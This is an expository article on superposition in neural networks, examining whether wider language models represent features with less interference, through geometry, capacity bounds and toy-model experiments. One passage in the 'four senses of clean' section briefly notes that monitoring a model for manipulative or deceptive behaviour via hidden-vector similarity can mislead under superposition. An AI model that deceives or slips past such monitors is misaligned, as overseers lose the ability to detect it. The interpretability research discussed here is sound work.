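# Model size and interference between features in neural networks

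## What it means for a model to represent features cleanly

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text. Models with more parameters generally predict better, and one proposed explanation is that their representations are cleaner. Networks seem to represent many more properties of their input than they have separate places for, so the properties share places and interfere with one another. A larger model has more places, so it should have less interference. However, "cleaner" can mean several different things.

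### Hidden vectors and features

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each layer in turn takes this vector as input and modifies it. The length of the list is the model's width, m. Geometrically, a hidden vector is an arrow in m-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. A text can refer to the bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in any of hundreds of languages, and a model predicts the next token better if it treats all of these as the same thing. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the bridge across languages and to pictures of it, and it reached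 its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. Clamping the feature at ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. This shows that the feature affects the output, whereas the other results show only a correlation.

Researchers usually take features to be directions. Suppose feature i has the direction wᵢ, an arrow of length 1, and is present with strength xᵢ. With n features in all, the hidden vector is the sum

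h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

A later layer can read feature i by taking the inner product of h and wᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), which measures how far h points along wᵢ. The familiar evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues cite this result in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic paper on which much later work builds, but they treat the general claim as a hypothesis.

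Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. They consider three and work with the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. (A neuron is a single entry of the hidden vector, in layers where the architecture gives single entries a special role.) They call this definition slightly circular. It also assumes that features will separate in a large enough network, which is a reason for caution when studying how model size affects interference.

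### Three features in two dimensions

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Perpendicular directions have an inner product of zero, so a reading along one picks up nothing from the others. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and the effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector of a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors, one for each meaning.

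*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes an example small enough to work through by hand. It has three features and a width of 2, with the features' directions spaced 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative numbers are interference. Many networks pass their readings through a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The readings then become 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions without error, provided that only one is present at a time.

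The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 1/2, so both read 1/2. If the first has strength 2 and the second strength 1, the second reads 0 (1 − 2/2 = 0). If all three are present at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the hidden vector is zero, the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the hidden vector could distinguish those two cases.

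In general, the reading of feature i is its true strength xᵢ plus the sum, over every other feature j, of xⱼ times the inner product of wᵢ and wⱼ. Only features present in the input contribute, so interference depends on k, the number of features active in a single input, as well as on n, the total number of features.

Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of the three features is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others. If they share two dimensions, errors occur when two or more features coincide, which happens in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third produces an error whenever the third is present, in 100 inputs out of 10,000, which is more than thirty times as often. Sharing loses its advantage only when each feature is present in half of all inputs.

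Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and language has many of them. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about several of them, though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Reserving a whole dimension for each such person would be a poor design.

### The scaling argument

From here it is a short way to an argument about size:

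1. The world, and the text that people write about it, has more features than any model has dimensions.
2. Because most features are rare, a model can represent more of them than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap.
3. Overlap adds error, since a reading of one feature picks up part of the others.
4. A wider model has more room, so its features can lie closer to right angles.
5. Larger models therefore represent their features more cleanly, and for that reason they predict better.

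The argument rests on a hypothesis by Elhage and colleagues that the networks people train are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network is imaginary, with a neuron for every feature and no interference. The real network does roughly the same computation in fewer dimensions, and interference is the noise in the simulation. If the hypothesis is right, superposition may in effect make a model much bigger than it is.

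A model that is actually larger may not have less noise from superposition. The 2022 paper leaves open whether superposition would go away with enough scale, remain a constant fraction of the represented features, or even increase. The imaginary network represents the same features as the small model, only without interference, but an actual larger model trained on the same text may use its extra dimensions for features that the smaller one never had.

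In the 2024 podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked why a bigger model learns more from the same data, and whether it simply has more space. Bricken, who worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) at Anthropic, gave what he called "my very naive take". He said that a model that has to predict the whole internet must compress a great deal and tolerate a lot of interference, and that a bigger model can have "cleaner representations to work with". Douglas did not make this claim. When asked to explain superposition, Bricken also said that a model packs in more features than it has parameters, but the paper he was summarising compares features with dimensions, which are far fewer than parameters. These were remarks in a conversation, not research findings.

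Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, turn the argument into a theory. They start from the fact that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Representing more things than dimensions "naturally leads to errors", according to the slides of their conference talk. They distinguish two regimes. Under weak superposition, a model represents only the most frequent features, with almost no overlap, while under strong superposition it represents all of them and they all overlap.

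The scaling argument requires real models to be in the strong superposition regime, because only there does extra width reduce interference. A larger model also improves under weak superposition, but by adding features that the smaller model left out. The features already there had little interference to reduce. Liu and colleagues argue that real language models are in the strong regime.

Another objection is that a wider model may not have more room for each feature. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), internet text has a long tail of useful concepts, so the number of features a model must encode grows with its capacity. The evidence is indirect. Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's hidden vectors from a few active entries in a large dictionary, and larger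 models need larger dictionaries. If this is because larger models encode more features, the pressure to share dimensions remains at every size, and larger models may not represent features more cleanly.

### Width, parameters and scaling laws

The argument is about width, but people who call a model "larger" usually mean that it has more parameters in total. Liu and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the total number of parameters, N, is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples N if the number of layers stays the same, while doubling the number of layers doubles N without adding any dimensions to the hidden vector.

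Developers usually increase both width and depth. In the Chinchilla models, which researchers trained to study scaling, the number of parameters N grew roughly as the width m to the power 2.52, so a model with ten times the parameters was only about two and a half times as wide. Liu and colleagues also observe that models seem to have grown mainly in depth between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters. In that range, the argument that wider models have more room for features gives little reason to expect cleaner ones, though the added layers may have other effects.

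A scaling law describes how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as a power law when parameters, data or compute grow. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write it as L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants.

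Such a law does not explain why larger models predict better. Less interference is one possible explanation. Larger models may also approximate complicated functions more closely or acquire more separate skills, two explanations that Liu and colleagues review. Better prediction is therefore not, by itself, evidence that larger models have cleaner features.

### Four senses of "clean"

The simplest sense is pairwise overlap, the squared inner product of two feature directions of length 1. It is 1/4 for every pair of the three spokes. It depends only on the directions, not on the input. Overlap can make a model harder to monitor. Elhage and colleagues describe someone who checks for manipulative behaviour by testing whether a hidden vector resembles those from known cases of deception. Under superposition this test can mislead, because unrelated features may point partly the same way.

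Read-out noise is the total disturbance from all other active features when one feature is read, so it depends on the input. With the three spokes, pairwise overlap is always 1/4, but the disturbance in the first feature's reading (after the ReLU) is 0 when that feature is active alone, 1/2 when one other is also active at strength 1, and 1 when both others are. A model could therefore become noisier without changing its feature directions if it detected more features in each input.

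Legibility is how easily a person studying the model can say what a neuron, or a feature extracted by a sparse autoencoder, stands for. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In the interview with Patel, Bricken described a neuron that fires for "Chinese" but also for "fish", "trees" and the full stop in web addresses.

Gradient interference occurs when a training step that helps with one task undoes what the model had learned for another. This can happen because each step uses the gradient to shift the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on the current batch of examples. Huang and colleagues describe how this hurts rare tasks. A small model learns a little about a rare task from each example, then loses it as updates for common tasks take over the same resources. A large model handles the common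 tasks well enough that their updates become weak, so it retains what it learned about the rare task until the next example. In their mathematical analysis, the features of different tasks are at right angles to one another, so tasks can compete for a model's limited width even when their features don't overlap.

A model can improve in one of these senses and not in another, as the three-feature example shows. If that model gains a third dimension and training settles on the directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), each direction has length 1 and every pair is at right angles. Pairwise overlap falls from 1/4 to zero, which removes read-out noise for every possible combination of features. Yet every neuron is still polysemantic. The first neuron, which corresponds to the first entry of each list, responds to the first and second features with equal strength and to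 the third with the opposite sign, and the other two neurons are just as mixed. Shi and colleagues make the same point with two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees, and they add that rotating them back restores one feature per neuron with no information lost.

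## What geometry says about width and overlap

The scaling argument assumes that the features of a wider model can lie closer to right angles to each other. This is true for pairs of features, almost regardless of how many features there are. But the noise when a later layer reads a feature also depends on how many features are active at once, so it is not necessarily lower in a wider model.

### Random directions

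Two directions chosen at random in m dimensions have an average overlap of exactly 1/m. We can rotate the coordinates so that one of them becomes (1, 0, …, 0). Its inner product with the other direction, v, is then the first entry of v, and the overlap is the square of that entry. The squares of v's m entries add up to 1 because v has length 1. Since v is random, every entry has the same average square, so each square averages 1/m.

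The inner product of two random directions is negative as often as positive, and its typical size is 1/√m, or 0.031 at a width of 1,024, 0.016 at 4,096 and 0.008 at 16,384. Even at a width of 1,024, two random directions are typically within two degrees of a right angle. Quadrupling the width halves the typical inner product and cuts the pairwise overlap to a quarter.

### The best possible arrangement

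Training does not choose directions at random, so one might expect it to find an arrangement with much less overlap. The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, limits how much less. Shi and colleagues outline the proof. Write the inner products of all n directions in an n-by-n table, with ones down the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to n, and at most m of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries, and this total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each. It is then m × (n/m)², or n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n to be shared among n(n − 1) entries, so the mean pairwise overlap is at least

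(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The largest inner product, ignoring sign, cannot be smaller than the square root of this mean, so it is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is the Welch bound. For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1/2, which is the value for the three spokes at 120 degrees.

When n is much larger than m, the fraction (n − m)/(n − 1) is close to 1, and the bound approaches √(1/m), the typical inner product of random directions. With ten features per dimension, the lowest possible mean overlap is about 0.9/m, and with a hundred it is about 0.99/m. In a crowded layer, arranging the features carefully can therefore make the mean overlap only slightly lower than it would be with random directions.

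The same numbers show that going from ten features per dimension to a thousand barely changes the mean overlap. This weakens one objection to the scaling argument, that larger models also represent more features. As long as training spreads feature directions about as evenly as chance would, mean pairwise overlap falls as 1/m, even if the number of features n grows much faster than the number of dimensions m.

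In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how much the worst pair is likely to overlap when the directions' entries are random signs. For a million such directions at a width of 4,096, their calculation gives a 99% chance that no inner product exceeds about 0.13, which is eight times the Welch bound.

An arrangement can meet the Welch bound exactly only if every pair of directions has the same inner product, apart from its sign. Such directions are called equiangular, and m dimensions can hold at most m(m + 1)/2 of them. This limit holds because each direction w defines a symmetric m-by-m matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is the product of w's entries a and b, and the matrices of distinct equiangular directions are always linearly independent. It takes only m(m + 1)/2 numbers to specify a symmetric m-by-m matrix, so at most that many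 can be linearly independent. In two dimensions the limit is three, which the three spokes reach. At a width of 4,096 it is about 8.4 million. With more features than that, some pairs must overlap more than others, and the worst pair must lie above the Welch bound. The limit applies only to perfectly even arrangements, and the number of directions that are merely close to perpendicular can grow exponentially with m.

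### From pairwise overlap to read-out noise

Suppose k other features are active at strength 1 when a layer reads a feature. Each adds its inner product with the feature being read, typically 1/√m in size. If the signs are random, these contributions partly cancel. Their variances add up to k/m, so the read-out noise has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives the same variance for random directions. The features need not have negative strengths in that case, because random directions make the signs of the inner products random.

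The table below applies the formula to three widths. It also gives the expected number of false detections per million absent features, assuming that the noise is normally distributed and that a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 1/2.

| Width m | Mean pairwise overlap | Noise with k = 50 | False detections per million, k = 50 | Noise if k grows in step with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
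| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.22 | about 12,000 | 0.22 (k = 50) |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.11 | about 3 | 0.22 (k = 200) |
| 16,384 | 0.00006 | 0.055 | practically none | 0.22 (k = 800) |

At a width of 1,024 the typical inner product is only 0.031, but 50 features active at once still make the readings unreliable. Extra width solves the problem if the number of active features, k, stays at 50. If k grows in proportion to the width, the noise stays at 0.22 and the larger model is no cleaner in this sense, even though its pairwise overlap has fallen sixteenfold. If k grows as the square root of the width, the noise falls slowly, to 0.16 and then 0.11.

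The scaling argument therefore depends on how many features larger models represent and how many they activate at once, which geometry does not determine. The number active at once, k, plausibly grows with model size. Given the same sentence, a small model might activate features for English and court cases, while a larger one also activates features for sarcasm, misquoted statutes and text from novels.

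Counting k is also hard because the same input can be described with a few specific features or a larger number of general ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes a theorem that if a dictionary's features occur in a sufficiently rich set of combinations, any dictionary with even one feature fewer that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many active features for some input. An estimate of k therefore depends on the size of the dictionary used.

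### How many features a layer can hold

The noise formula also gives an estimate of how wide a layer must be. Suppose that all n readings have to be within ε of their true values, except with probability δ. Vompa proves that for random directions and no other source of noise, a width of

(2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

is enough. For a million features, fifty of them active, with ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, that is about 7,600. Raising the number of features to a billion raises the width only to about 10,400, whereas doubling the number of active features doubles it. This is again a reason to worry more about k than about n.

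Vompa used simulations to check a normal approximation to the noise, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and a width of 512. The predicted failure rates approached the observed ones as failures became rare. However, the theorem assumes that feature directions are uniformly random and that the set of active features is independent of them. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

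Garg and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that one fixed set of linear readers be accurate to within ε for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. Cancellation then doesn't help, because in some combinations the errors from overlap all have the same sign. A simple way to meet the requirement is to keep every inner product below ε/k, so that k of them cannot add up to more than ε. Inner products shrink only as 1/√m, so this takes a width proportional to k² log n. With the constants in their proof and the same million features and tolerance, that width is about 6,400 dimensions for five active features and 640,000 for fifty.

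They also prove that any linear scheme needs a width of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k), so none can do much better. The proof, in outline, uses the table of how strongly each reader responds to each feature. This table has rank at most m, and a low-rank table with large entries on the diagonal must also have large entries off the diagonal. Applying this to every sufficiently large group of features, they find a reader that responds appreciably to at least 2k wrong features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input with those k features active produces an error larger than ε. The lower bound still holds when features are either present or absent, and adding a bias and a ReLU to the readers does not remove it.

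The k² comes from reading features in a single linear step. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers every combination exactly from a width of order k log(n/k). It does this by searching, over many steps, for the sparsest set of features that would produce the observed vector. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can implement algorithms of this kind, but it's unknown to what extent trained models do so.

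A guarantee for every combination of features is probably too strict for a language model, because real text contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The random case is probably too lenient, because the features that occur together in text are often related, and their directions may be too. In both cases, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width if k stays fixed. Garg and colleagues take this as theoretical support for the superposition hypothesis.

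Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in particular models. A model's embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Guha computes the cosine similarity of every pair of these vectors (their inner product after scaling to length 1) and uses the mean plus two standard deviations as the model's tolerance for overlap. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with a width of 4,096, this tolerance is 0.0645. Guha then runs an optimiser that pushes up to 32,000 directions apart, and uses the results to fit a formula relating the number of directions to the width and the tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, the formula gives about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions.

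The estimate of 40 million directions is very uncertain. Guha extrapolates it from data on tens of thousands of directions, and a simpler formula that Guha also tries fits the same data almost as well but gives about two billion for the same model. The estimate is even more sensitive to the tolerance. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by nearly a million. Guha acknowledges that the tolerance is a heuristic, that the absolute values are unreliable, and that room for 40 million directions does not mean the model has learned 40 million features.

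Another problem is that the formula treats the tolerance as the largest inner product between any two directions, while the estimate sets it two standard deviations above the mean, a limit that many pairs of token vectors exceed. For random directions at a width of 4,096, the same calculation would give a tolerance of 0.031 regardless of how many there were. The measured tolerance therefore probably does not indicate how tightly the model has packed its features.

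Guha also reports that, among models whose token vectors are nearly perpendicular, wider models have a lower tolerance, though only a few of those models are wider than 6,000. Guha suggests that larger models may favour reliable retrieval over capacity. But random directions would show the same trend, because the spread of their inner products shrinks as 1/√m.

### Computing with overlapping features

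Besides storing features for later layers to read, a network has to compute new features from old ones, for example "a legal text in French" from "a legal text" and "in French". Shi and colleagues review two sets of results from 2024, by Adler and Shavit and by Hänni and colleagues, on how wide a network must be to compute features in superposition.

Adler and Shavit consider features that are either present or absent, with at most two present at once. The network must output a list of p ANDs, each of which is true when both features of a given pair are present. The same architecture must be able to produce the list in any order when only its parameters are changed. Specifying an order takes about p log p bits. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter can store a number of bits proportional to m², so p can be at most of order m²/log m. Adler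 and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit.

Under these assumptions, doubling the width lets a layer compute a little under four times as many features, while the number it could store grows exponentially with width. Doubling the width also quadruples the number of parameters in each layer, so the number of computable features per parameter stays roughly constant. If larger models do compute more features in this way, they will have more features per dimension than smaller ones. By the Welch calculation, this would barely change the mean pairwise overlap, but it could increase the number of features active in each input, which would increase the read-out noise.

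Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a whole family of tasks, and a single task can need less width. Hänni and colleagues study one fixed task, computing the AND of every pair among n features. Each neuron in their construction receives a random subset of the features and fires only if at least two of them are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present. Other active features make some of those neurons fire by mistake, but if few features are active, the mistakes are rare and average out. For a fixed k, the required width grows only as about √n, even when the inputs are in superposition. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit because the parameters don't have to specify which of many possible lists to compute.

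Errors build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating layers that compute with layers in which a ReLU rounds the noisy readings back towards 0 or 1. On their account, a network of width m can then imitate a circuit of width about m^1.5 as long as few features are active throughout, though it needs twice the depth and fails on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is only a proof sketch. If real networks do something similar, a model could reduce interference by adding layers without becoming wider, which would matter for models that have grown mainly in depth.

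Mathematicians designed the weights in all of these constructions, and training is not guaranteed to find them. The bounds also omit constants that can be enormous. In a version of the all-pairs task where each input has its own neuron, the width grows as the eighth power of log n. For a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the result has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

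### Overlap that reflects meaning

Some overlap may be useful, although the calculations above treat it as harmful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) cites a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that similar representations of related things "automatically give rise to generalizations", because what a network learns about one thing carries over to the others. Making every feature perpendicular would remove this benefit.

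Kozlowski and colleagues looked for overlap of this kind in the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They defined each of 28 semantic axes, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between the vectors in ten pairs of antonyms. They compared the positions of 301 words along these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis.

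The axes themselves overlapped. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs had cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. At a width of 4,096, random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.016, though chance overlap in the model is probably higher because token vectors don't fill the space evenly. But chance would not explain why the cosine similarity of two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales went together. Some of the overlap carries information, since the match between the model's word positions and the human ratings fell by about 20% after whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between dimensions.

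Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. If the 32 axes they used had been perpendicular, any three components would have accounted for about 9% of the total variance. The first three principal components accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. The larger model, with a width of 8,192 against 3,072, may therefore separate related features better, but two models are too few to tell. The measurements also came from different relative depths, 30% of the way through the smaller model and 50% through the larger.

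In both studies, the overlap affected behaviour. When the researchers pushed a word's representation along one axis, the model's judgement of the word on other axes also shifted, in proportion to their cosine similarity with the first. Making "winter" more beautiful made Gemma more likely to call it kind. In the smallest Gemma model, side effects averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes. The side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but so was the effect on the intended axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference to the larger model's resistance to steering rather than to more independent features.

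Overlap of this kind undermines the √(k/m) formula's assumption that signs are random. Related features tend to be active together, and their overlaps tend to push a reading in the same direction. If ten active features each have an inner product of 0.1 with an absent one, the absent feature's reading is 1, as though it were fully present. Ten unrelated features at a width of 4,096 would produce noise of only about 0.05. Extra width does not remove the larger disturbance if the overlap comes from the features' meanings rather than from a lack of room. The disturbance often helps, because a text that mentions Christmas is probably about December. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example where a model must do without such associations.

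A layer can in principle keep useful overlap and still read features separately, because it can read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a reader for "cat" that is perpendicular to "happy" picks up nothing from "happy". If two features have an inner product of 0.3, such a reader needs to be only about 5% longer than the feature directions to give the correct reading, which amplifies other noise by the same proportion. A layer with more features than dimensions cannot do this for all of them at once. Shi and colleagues show that if every feature varies independently in every input, the best linear readers still leave a total squared error proportional to n − m, the number of features minus the number of dimensions. With ten features per dimension, that is 90% of the error from ignoring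 the input altogether.

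## Toy models trained at different widths

Geometry limits how far apart features can lie at a given width, but it doesn't determine whether training a wider network will spread the same features further apart or add new ones. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can count how many the trained network represents.

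### Compressing a list of features and rebuilding it

The standard toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the list by a matrix W to produce a hidden vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. To read the features back, the model takes the inner product of h with each column, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

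h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in all features, each weighted by an importance that the researchers assign to that feature. After training, a column of W with length near 1 means that the model represents the corresponding feature, and a length near 0 means that the model has dropped it.

In one experiment, the model had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were always present, the model gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important features. A version without the ReLU represented only the top five, no matter how sparse the features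 were.

The ReLU removes negative errors, as in the example of three features in two dimensions. A slightly negative bias helps with positive errors too, since it pushes small ones below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Without a ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers it.

### When sharing a dimension pays

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The model can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or keep both by pointing them in opposite directions. Here the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I ≤ 1, and each is present with probability p. The biases are zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

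Dropping the second feature costs I × p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. If the two features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are present, which has probability p². Both readings are then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6, so sharing costs p²(1 + I)/6. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

p < 2I/(1 + I).

Two equally important features should share a dimension unless both are always present. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when each is present in less than about 18% of inputs. The best arrangement changes abruptly at that threshold, from ignoring the second feature to representing it at full length.

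Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found it in trained models as well as in calculations. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that features were present from 1 to 0.01, training ten models at each setting. Depending on these two values, the model dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or superposed it on the first.

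The exact boundaries depend on details of the setup. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment on the 2022 paper, calculated the loss exactly for a version without biases and found that when both features are common and important, the model can also give them the same direction and read out their average for each. They also describe a different toy model, analysed by Scherlis and colleagues, in which sharing can be optimal only if a feature's kurtosis (the average fourth power of its strength, divided by the square of the average second power) exceeds 3. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, always at the same strength but with a random sign, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing can be optimal only if p is less than a third. Both models favour sharing when features are rare, but their thresholds differ.

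### Extra width can go to extra features

Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity levels, it represented about two features per dimension, arranged in opposing pairs. At other settings, some features formed triangles, where each feature had two-thirds of a dimension, or pentagons, where each had two-fifths. The researchers suspect that these neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

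In the same setup, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned, as long as there were many more features than dimensions. Each feature's share of a dimension stayed the same.

The wider model uses all its extra room to represent features that the narrower model dropped, so a later layer still reads each feature with the same amount of noise. If a feature has a share D of a dimension, its squared inner products with all the other features add up to 1/D − 1, which is 1 for opposing pairs and 1.5 for pentagons, whatever the width. Doubling the width spreads this total over twice as many features, which halves the average squared inner product. But twice as many represented features are active in a typical input, so the noise stays the same.

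### Weight decay as a control on superposition

Liu and colleagues adapted the toy model to study how loss changes with width. They made all features equally important but varied their frequency, so the probability pᵢ that feature i is present falls with its rank i. Feature strengths range from 0 to 2, and by default each input contains one feature on average. Errors in frequent features matter more because those features occur more often.

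To control superposition separately from the data, the researchers used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If a feature reduces the loss too little to offset this shrinkage, its vector ends up with a length near zero. The researchers also used negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every feature's vector towards 1, so even rare features keep a direction. A weight decay of 0.1 produced weak superposition, where the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions, while −1 produced strong superposition, where it represented every feature.

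The larger experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Their feature frequencies fell with rank exponentially, linearly or as a power law. The smaller experiments had 1,000 features, widths from 10 to 100 and ten weight decay settings. In these, the i-th feature's frequency was proportional to 1/i^α, with 17 values of α from 0 (all features equally common) to 2 (a few features dominate).

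### How loss falls with width

Under weak superposition, almost all of the loss came from features that the model had dropped. Each dropped feature contributes its frequency times the average square of its strength, which is 4/3, so the loss is

L ≈ (4/3) × (the sum of pᵢ over all dropped features).

Measured losses were slightly higher than this formula gives because the models did not keep exactly the most frequent features. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, and there are far more features than dimensions, the sum falls as 1/m^(α−1). With other frequency patterns, the loss need not follow a power law.

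Under strong superposition the model drops no features, so this formula predicts almost no loss. The remaining loss comes from overlap between pairs of features, which averages about 1/m, so the loss should fall as 1/m for many frequency patterns. In the larger experiments, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 for the power law and 0.89 for linear frequencies.

The two regimes differ greatly under the linear pattern. Widening a weakly superposed model from 32 to 1,024 dimensions lets it represent about 10% of the features instead of 0.3%, which reduces its loss by only 18% according to the formula above. Under strong superposition, where the exponent is 0.89, the same widening reduces the loss by a factor of about 22.

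For power-law frequencies, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent under strong superposition is approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). The table compares this rule with the exponent for ideal weak superposition, which is α − 1.

| α | Exponent, weak | Extra width needed to halve the loss | Exponent, strong | Extra width needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 32 times | 1 | 2 times |
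| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 times | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 | 2 times | 2 | 1.4 times |

Loss therefore falls in the weak regime because the model represents more features, and in the strong regime because the same features overlap less. However, Liu and colleagues found that among models of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower losses. A model that drops most features represents the rest with very little overlap, but it makes large errors whenever a dropped feature appears. So the last step of the scaling argument, that cleaner features lead to better predictions, holds only when the models being compared represent the same features.

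### Rare features may stay crowded

In the trained models with strong superposition, the vectors for frequent features were slightly longer than 1 and overlapped about as little as the Welch bound allows. Rarer features had shorter vectors that overlapped more. Roughly m²/2 features had the longer vectors with less overlap, which is close to the largest number of equiangular directions possible in m dimensions.

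A model of width 10 has room for about 50 uncrowded features out of 1,000, and a model of width 45 or so has room for all of them. While some features were still crowded, their squared overlaps could be close to 1, and some of these overlaps hardly fell as the model became wider. A wider model then has less interference mainly because more of its features are uncrowded. A model of width 4,096 has room for about 8.4 million uncrowded features, far more than the number of tokens in a vocabulary but perhaps not more than the number of features in a large language model.

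The rule for the exponent may come from the way these two groups contribute to the loss. The uncrowded features contribute a loss that falls as 1/m. If overlaps among the crowded features do not shrink as m grows, their contribution is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). But at large m, the sum of these two terms should fall at the slower of the two rates, and the observed exponent matches the faster one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training concentrates on the most frequent features as α increases, so the rarer ones account for most of the loss. They did not solve the model mathematically, and they describe the rule as an observation.

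They also trained models with widths from 50 to 150, wide enough for all 1,000 features to fit into the uncrowded group. The exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5. For larger α, it rose, but by less than the rule predicts. They concluded that dividing features into two groups is too simple, and that a feature's share of the space probably shrinks gradually as the feature becomes less frequent.

### From partial to full representation

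Liu and colleagues used the optimiser to impose strong superposition, so their experiments do not show when training would produce it on its own. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained a similar toy model without weight decay. Their main experiments used 10,000 equally important and equally common features, with an average of 50 present in each input.

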